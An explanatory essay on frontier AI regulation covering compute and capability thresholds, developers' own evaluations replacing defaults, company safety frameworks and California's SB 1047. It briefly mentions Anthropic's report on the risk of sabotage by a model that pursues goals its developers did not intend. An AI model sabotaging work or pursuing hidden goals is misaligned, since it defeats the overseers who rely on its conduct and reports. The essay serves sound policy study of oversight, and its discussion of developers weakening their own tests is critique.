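# Default capability thresholds and developers' own evaluations in frontier AI regulation

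## What a default threshold is and how a developer's evaluation can replace it

Governments rarely want to regulate a spam filter in the same way as an AI system that might help somebody build a biological weapon. Concerns about this kind of misuse centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A law can separate these from other models by sorting models into tiers, each with its own set of duties. Developers of models in a lower tier might only have to publish some documentation, while developers of models in a higher tier must also test for dangerous abilities, guard the model against theft and report accidents.

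Ideally, a regulator would set a capability threshold, a level of ability (such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon) at which stricter duties begin. But nobody can tell what a model can do from its description, and before training there is no model to test. Legislators have therefore turned to training compute, which can be counted. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A compute threshold is a set amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in the EU AI Act. One NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore keep about 53,000 of them busy for a week.

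A default capability threshold sets the tier that the regulator assigns to a model unless someone shows that another tier fits. Hardly anyone thinks the threshold measures danger. The developer may offer a substitute evaluation, which is its own assessment of the model, to replace the default result. Lawyers call this arrangement presumption and rebuttal. It has force because the developer bears the burden of proof, so the default tier applies unless the developer produces convincing evidence against it.

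### The scheme in order

A hypothetical country has two regulatory tiers, divided at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A company plans to use twice that amount to train a model that translates between several hundred languages.

The company can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and that estimate alone places the model in the upper tier. The company will have made the estimate anyway for its budget, since Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price.

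The duties of that tier apply at once. The company notifies the regulator, protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all a thief would need to copy) and prepares tests for dangerous abilities. The practical reason for starting with a crude trigger is that these duties can begin early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can estimate compute in advance, but they learn test results only after development and the effect on the public only after release. If the security duty began only after a worrying test result, it would come too late for a model stolen during training.

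Once the model exists, the company tests it and submits evidence that it gives no real help with weapons or cyberattacks. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made to draw out the model's best performance, because almost any model will look harmless in a half-hearted test. A reviewer then accepts or rejects the evidence. The reviewer may be the regulator or an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests models or checks the developer's assessment. The reviewer can reject unconvincing evidence without proving that the translation model is dangerous, and the model then keeps its default classification.

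If the reviewer accepts the developer's evaluation, the model drops to the lower tier and the heavier duties lapse. Heim and Koessler describe a similar arrangement, in which regulators may attach precautionary measures to a compute threshold, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary. The reviewer can later reopen the case and move the model back up if an accident, a better prompting method or a new program that lets the model use outside tools shows abilities that the original tests missed.

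### Why a regulator would want both halves

A default requires no knowledge of the particular model, so a regulator that has little can still apply it. A cautious default also puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, which can do so most easily. If the regulator had to prove danger before any duty applied, a developer that tested little would be unlikely to face any, because poor tests produce few alarming results. Under a cautious default, that developer stays in the strict tier until it produces better evidence.

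Letting a developer's evaluation replace the default threshold makes up for how crude the threshold is. Otherwise, the translation company would bear the regulatory costs meant for a weapons-capable model for as long as it sold its product. The option also gives developers a financial reason to test well, provided the reviewer can tell a thorough test from one that merely makes the model look safe. That is hard to do because present tests are so unreliable.

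Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written in 2024 after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, argues against dropping the default threshold and testing every new model for dangerous abilities. Such tests are slow and expensive, and requiring them for every model would mean thousands of evaluations of systems that foreseeably pose no such risk, at a cost that large companies could absorb but start-ups could not. The piece favours using a compute threshold to decide whose models need testing, then using the test results to decide on restrictions. It concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that the threshold misses. The strength of its argument depends on how many such models there are, and therefore on how well compute predicts danger.

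The rules could also let developers judge for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on an earlier New York AI rule that did this, and hardly any of the regulated companies acted as though it applied to them. With a compute threshold, by contrast, an outside party can at least in principle check the figure. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can distort companies' self-assessments and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay under a threshold. Letting a developer's own evaluation replace the default threshold carries the same risk, which is why the scheme needs the reviewer.

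### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew an early distinction between three kinds of threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. One of these, the risk threshold, states how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. Other industries have risk thresholds. American aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in ten thousand per plant-year.

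| Threshold | What it counts | When a developer can know it | Role that Koessler and colleagues give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | First filter for scrutiny and some precautions |
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | Once there is a model to test | Main trigger for further safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Only as an estimate, and still an unreliable one | Ideal in theory; for now, a help in setting capability thresholds |

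Measures further down the table are closer to what the regulator cares about but harder to estimate. Risk depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack, so two experts can agree on a model's abilities and still disagree widely about the danger. Koessler and colleagues see one advantage in setting a limit on any of these measures beforehand, because a company then cannot decide after seeing its results that the level it reached was acceptable all along. They add that the same pressure may instead lead the company to lower its estimates.

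The meaning of "capability threshold" is not quite settled. Schuett and colleagues define it by both a model's abilities and the adequacy of its safeguards. A narrower definition, based on abilities alone, separates the threshold from the duties it triggers.

### Where compute misleads

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but acknowledge that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's loss, its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but all three relationships are imprecise.

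A compute threshold can cover a large model that has no dangerous abilities, like the invented translator, and miss a small one that does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of systems trained on particular kinds of data, which might be dangerous in one area though they score poorly on general tests. Both errors get worse over time. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, some of which regulators may by then know to be harmless. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, below the threshold. Heim and Koessler therefore find reasons both to raise a threshold over time and to lower it.

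Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, opens one of the two largest gaps. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning then used around 1% as much compute, and about 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. Yet they also reported estimates that improvements made after the main run, including fine-tuning, can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Their figures for how much compute fine-tuning uses are now outdated. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how the performance of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, rose as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main run.

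*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends counting fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute. It also describes how a developer could get under the threshold by training a strong model, never selling it, and using its outputs to train a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. Such techniques can reduce the compute needed for equal ability by up to a factor of about ten, and a regulator that looks only at products on the market would see only the smaller model.

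The other large gap is inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a request. A model that samples many answers or reasons at length can do better than its training compute would suggest. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so it performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos are more cautious. They estimate that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute replace about two of training compute, after which the gains usually flatten. The exceptions are mathematics and coding, where five to six replace three to four. They warn that the underlying experiments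 were not designed to measure this trade-off. Ord accepts that plateaus are the main limit at present but thinks they are receding quickly.

Heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, which provides some protection. It provides less when a user wants only a few answers, and Ord expects the threat to appear first in that form, with very large multipliers on a small number of important tasks.

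Adding inference compute to the count does not work well, because the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The rule would cover dangerous uses rather than dangerous models, and uses are harder to police. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose training prepares them to use long inference, but acknowledges that this would make the rule more complicated. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no regulator that had adopted either idea, and reports that the EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and the emerging British guidance do not address inference.

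The compute count is also less reliable than it looks. Heim and Koessler list external checking among the strengths of compute, because the companies that rent out processors can see how much a customer uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects that, in practice, regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a training threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of processors, which would no longer be true if developers learned to spread one large training run over many small sites.

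Developers' evaluations can correct over-inclusion, because a developer whose harmless model is above the threshold has every reason to submit one. They do not correct under-inclusion, because a developer whose dangerous model is below the threshold has no extra duty and gains nothing by volunteering an evaluation. Correcting that error requires the regulator to have a separate power to move such models into a higher tier. Replacing the threshold with an evaluation can also add errors through false clearance, the placing of a dangerous model in too low a tier.

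### Replacing the test, the threshold or the safeguard

Letting a developer's own evaluation count can mean any of three concessions. In the translation company's case, the company replaces only the test, with a better measurement of where its model falls. The law still sets which abilities are too dangerous and what must follow from them. A reviewer who doubts the result can repeat the test.

A company replaces the threshold when it decides for itself how much help with a weapon is too much. This decision is a judgement about what risk other people should bear, which experiments can't settle. Koessler and colleagues say regulators are the most legitimate actors to make it, and most of Schuett's participants thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

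A developer that replaces the safeguard keeps the same measurement and limit but chooses its own protection. Koessler and colleagues describe the simplest form, in which a company above a risk threshold may use any measures that bring the estimated risk below the threshold before it proceeds. The regulator then does not have to write today's methods into law. But the reviewer has to judge whether the protection works against attackers who will adapt to it, and a finding about what the model can do does not establish that.

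A single document from a developer may make all three replacements at once, so a regulator that meant to accept only a better test can also end up accepting the developer's view of tolerable risk. Few AI laws contain the full scheme, from an easily checked trigger to the reopening of a decision. The AI cases show parts of it, such as a default with no clear way to rebut it or a developer's evaluation with no public default.

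## Company safety frameworks: developers set the thresholds and run the tests

Company safety frameworks, the policies in which developers link capability thresholds to safeguards, mostly have no regulator-set default for a developer's evaluation to replace. The developer writes the threshold, chooses the test and judges the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such a policy, and nine of them set capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish a framework but still lets them define the thresholds in it.

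### METR's cheap test and its thorough one

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published that September, proposed that each developer state what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would name the test results that signal danger, the protections needed, how to catch early warnings, how the company would respond if abilities outran its protections (including a pause), and how outsiders could check all this.

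METR hoped the policies would win over both people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature, since development would stop only where tests found danger. This would work, METR added, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It called the policies a first step that companies could take themselves, not a substitute for regulation. METR also accepted that a company might keep scaling up unsafely if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

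In March 2024 METR published an example protocol for measuring one kind of danger, from AI systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without waiting for human help. A small team could run it in about a month for a few million dollars, which is cheap beside the cost of training a frontier model. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks about four times as long. At level 6, where tasks take 64 to 256 hours, the example is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet. The tester works out the model's average success rate at each level, adds up the seven averages to get a sum S, and converts it into a time horizon:

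horizon in hours = 4^S / 60

One of METR's illustrative models completes 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the five lowest levels and none at higher levels. Its S is 3.34, and its horizon is about 1.7 hours.

METR thought that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold. It called this bound very conservative, and the illustrative model already exceeds it. But METR didn't think crossing the bound should lead straight to expensive safeguards, and suggested that the developer will often do better to pause and build more thorough, better targeted tests. Such a conservative bound is easier to accept when crossing it leads only to a delay and more testing.

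The single score can be lower for a model that completes some of the harder tasks. Another of METR's illustrative models completes a fifth of the tasks at level 6, the level with the botnet, and gets a horizon of 2.8 hours. A more consistent model that fails every task at the top two levels gets 8.2 hours. METR conceded that task length is not a great measure of dangerous ability.

A more serious problem is that the developer writes the thorough test after seeing the result of the simpler one. METR warned that developers might then face intense pressure, and have ample opportunity, to design the new test to give the result they want. It called for rigorous scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public. The pressure would come when a crossed threshold is delaying a model that the company has already paid to train.

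Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a similar move to two steps in October 2024. Its original 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation but no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically. It had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind did not require stricter safeguards. In the same revision, it stopped specifying its tests in advance, reasoning that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off false alarms and that its best tests change often.

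Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy, and the public knows about the lapses it found because it chose to publish them. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and in one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and noted in the new policy that its methods could not yet predict such margins with confidence. These changes may well be sensible, since rushed testing produces poor elicitation. Still, Anthropic missed the requirements, decided how much that mattered, and then rewrote the requirements itself.

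### When tests cannot rule a danger out

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether its model is above or below a threshold. Under METR's protocol, if a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold and the range of plausible scores still includes that threshold, it must either treat the model as above or repeat the tests until the whole range is below. Repeated tests need a statistical correction, because stopping at the first good result can make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI have followed a looser, non-statistical version of the rule, in which a model that might have a dangerous ability gets the stricter safeguards until tests rule that ability out. This works like a cautious default inside the company, with the burden of proof on whoever wants lighter safeguards.

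Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which covers training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says a model needs ASL-3 if it reaches the relevant threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. For Claude Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

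Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. According to METR, its tests of that model included trials of how much it helped novices, a measure of how well it automated the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. Opus 4 then did clearly better on the key evaluations, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It released Opus 4 with classifiers, separate AI programs that screen requests and answers for weapons information, and with more than 100 security controls. One of these limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to get them out and might be noticed. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further evaluation showed the model was below the threshold.

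In this case, doubt led the company to accept modest drawbacks, namely some extra computation and the occasional harmless request blocked by mistake. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard on 14 May, the same month it came into use. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

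*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the release, also objected that Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 without publicly defining that level. In 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its policy of May 2025 did not do so publicly. Anthropic did have a capability threshold to test against, added in March, which covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. But outsiders could not see what protections the company would have had to build if Opus 4 had crossed it.

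OpenAI's framework has two upper tiers, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a web browser and other software for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the model's February 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model).

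OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra one tier higher. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity, and Reuters reported that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in that field. By then the tighter controls had been in place for a little over three weeks. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers, but restricted its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Even the highest rating does not stop a release if OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient.

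In February 2026 Anthropic faced a similar doubt but reached the opposite verdict, determining that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to describe the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and to explain how it had addressed them. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out this ability was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

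The company applied the stricter standard to Opus 4 because it had difficulty ruling out an ability. With Opus 4.6, ruling out an ability was becoming harder, but the company's official position was that the model had not crossed the threshold, and it added a report to compensate. The evidence may have been quite different in the two cases, but outsiders can't easily tell, because "sufficiently far below" lets the company decide how much doubt is acceptable, whereas METR's example set a number.

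More testing may not settle such cases. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. This is a problem for METR's plan, which relies on the thorough test to decide what happens to a model that failed the cheap one. If the results come a model generation late, the precautionary tier becomes permanent in practice, and a company will accept that only while it can afford the safeguards.

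### Rewording the threshold

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they report a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. The scores measure written commitments, which may not match what the companies do. Two companies changed their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers compare versions.

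Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, had two separate cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks. According to the researchers, the company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September, merged them into one shared definition. The threshold for automated AI research no longer included a number either. Version 2.0 referred to substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, while Version 3.0 referred only to acceleration from "historical rates".

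The change is clearest in the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older version named particular abilities, such as help with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and military uses. In version 3.0, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the threshold if it helps actors with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. The new wording is closer to a risk threshold than to a capability threshold, so outsiders will find it harder to check.

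In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented version 3.0 as covering more risks and refining the company's risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the loss of precision. They acknowledge that Google DeepMind may have learned that the old thresholds were badly set, or may have changed only what it discloses. But without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't distinguish either case from a weakening of the framework. The company updated the framework again in April 2026, for the first time without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

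Anthropic's log records a change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons with potential damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could stand in for scarce human experts. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

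The change therefore lowers the bar for damage but appears to raise it for the model's contribution. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat of concern better. Two weeks after the May revision, the company wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed this threshold, which it labels CB-2. Under the February wording, help of that kind seems to be enough, and the verdict would have depended on how destructive the weapon could be. Under the July wording, it depends largely on whether the model can replace a specialist. Both thresholds are defensible, but a developer that changes its threshold so close to a decision invites the suspicion that METR warned about, even if the new threshold is better.

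A threshold can also move without anyone editing its text, if its baseline changes. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's July wording suggests another, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's framework instead sets its threshold at whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model can take Meta's model back below the threshold. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company, when deciding on a release, consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues point to the worry that companies could lower one another's standards step by step in this way. They also cite the reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

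### The end of the unconditional pause

Anthropic made the same argument when it rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge.

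The text of version 3.0 supports this, with two exceptions. First, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, Anthropic promises to delay if strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs.

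Version 3.4 applies the term "highly capable" if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In the company's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two years' progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

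The larger change is in how uncertainty affects Anthropic's obligations. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, uncertainty about the model led to stricter safeguards. The new commitments create a duty to delay only when there is clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic has no such duty when it is uncertain about competitors. It acknowledges that in many cases it will lack the information to say whether either situation applies.

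Anthropic's main reason is that risk depends on the whole industry. If a careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that ambiguous test results had made it hard to argue publicly for joint action, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the protections it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

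*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity to defend the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's 2023 account had allowed for the same exception. But the exception weakens the case for relying on such commitments, because it applies when competition is fiercest, which is also when a pause would matter most.

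Version 3.0 keeps part of the candour that METR attached to the exit. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models. It must say so if it considers a model a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals already pose. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must also approve it. External review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and oversight bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers.

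Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements, but they cannot overrule the company. Anthropic regards this arrangement as second best. In its recommendations for the industry, it says third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

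## California's SB 1047 and a 2024 model bill: exemption by the developer's own test

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks. SB 1047, a California bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener on 7 February 2024, would instead have set the strict tier in law, but it would have let developers decide whether their models could leave that tier. For its first four months, the bill contained most of the scheme: a compute threshold, duties that began before training, and an exemption based on the developer's own tests. It gave no reviewer the power to refuse the exemption. In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that relied on government permits instead.

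### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied its main duties only to "covered models". As introduced, the bill covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second test would have covered models that matched the large models of 2024 with less compute.

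Wiener dropped that test on 5 June. The California Legislature's version of that date covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute would cost more than $100 million at what the developer reasonably assessed to be average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold by some 40% before reaching the cost threshold. That gap widens as computing gets cheaper. The change reassured smaller companies, but MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that some supporters of regulation complained that covering only the largest and best-financed models weakened the bill.

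The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the compute needed to reach the bill's threshold.

The committee also found a loophole for copies. The bill exempted "derivative models" from most duties, and an unmodified copy counted as one, so a developer could train a model, copy it to other hardware and claim that those duties didn't apply to the copy. Fine-tuning was harder to deal with. The 5 June version treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute, and the committee proposed a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead. Yet it cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text).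 According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens.

### What the developer had to show

To qualify for the exemption, a model had to lack any "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. These harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from criminal conduct by a model acting on its own, and other threats of comparable severity. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it, so a developer could not rely on a test that made little effort to draw out such abilities.

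The February version of the bill called the exemption a "positive safety determination". The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It also had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for later modifications, such as further training, new tools or the removal of safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's policy at the time, the bill did not give a figure for the margin.

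A developer could determine that a model was exempt either before or after training it. Because an untrained model can't be tested, the bill let the developer exempt a planned model if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model the bill did not cover that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had the exemption. The second option meant one developer's error could lead to others, because a wrongly exempted model could be used to justify exempting the next.

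In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected almost any developer behind the leaders to qualify for the exemption, because by 2026 someone else would have trained a bigger model than $100 million could buy. But a developer could rely on a bigger model only if that model was itself exempt. If the leading models were dangerous, a developer slightly behind them would have had to test its own.

After training, the developer had to run the tests set out in its written safety and security protocol. It had to write the protocol before training began, and name the tests and the results that would be good enough in sufficient detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to give a copy to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. This partly addresses METR's worry that developers might design the thorough test after seeing the result of a simpler one. But a developer could still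 amend its protocol, as long as it sent the Division the new version within ten business days.

### A harmless model under SB 1047

The hypothetical translation company plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million by Heim and Koessler's figures, so even the narrower June version covers its model. The model is weak in every dangerous field, but it may still fail the comparison made before training. To pass, it has to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and it might well score higher on one that involves languages.

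The company therefore trains the model under the full set of duties. It must protect the weights against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut the model down promptly, and follow its protocol. When training ends, the company runs its tests. If it finds nothing, it determines for itself that the model is exempt, and most of the duties lapse immediately. It must still report some incidents, such as dangerous behaviour by the model that no user had requested, so *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, slightly overstates the relief when it describes a developer at this point as free of any obligations apart from the paperwork.

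The company had to file a certification giving the basis for the exemption and the methods and results of its tests. From April, the bill required the company to sign it under penalty of perjury. But the company could file up to 30 days after it began selling the model, so customers might be using the model before any official had seen the evidence. The exemption did not need the Division's approval, and the bill gave the Division no power to reject it, though the Division could advise the Attorney General about a possible violation.

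Exemption mattered even more to developers that wanted to publish their models' weights, because they could not recall a model or supervise its use after release. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said they could release any covered model openly if they tested it and reasonably determined that it had no highly hazardous capabilities.

### Who answered for a mistake

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had no procedure for a developer that discovered its own error, but the bill had one by 16 April. A developer that made an error in good faith counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. The clause was narrow because it protected only the determination made before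 training, and 30 days is too short to catch a weakness that users discover after release.

For later discoveries, the outcome depended on whether the exemption had been reasonable. An unreasonable exemption did not relieve the developer of any obligations, so the developer would have been in breach all along. Under the bill, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had not accounted for a foreseeable risk, or a foreseeable weakness in its tests, that made the determination inaccurate. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government body, or a testing organisation cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release.

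Suppose that six months after release a university team connects the translation model to laboratory software and gets real help with a pathogen. If a standards body had warned about that combination before the release, the exemption was unreasonable. Under the June version, the company could face a civil penalty of up to 10% of its compute cost (about $14 million) for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. If nobody had noticed the problem, the exemption was reasonable though wrong, and the company would owe no penalty for relying on it. The public would bear that risk, except for what victims could recover under other laws.

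This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but it has two weaknesses. A rival's discovery counted even if the rival had kept it secret, so a careful company could be liable for overlooking something it had no way of knowing. The bill also set out no clear procedure for withdrawing an exemption that had been reasonable when the developer claimed it, although it required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically. New evidence could show that a model was dangerous without any official having to end its exemption.

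### The permit alternative

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) presented the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the group hoped members of Congress would adopt in whole or in part. The bill's main elements were permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and included a fast-track exemption for those that were plainly not dangerous.

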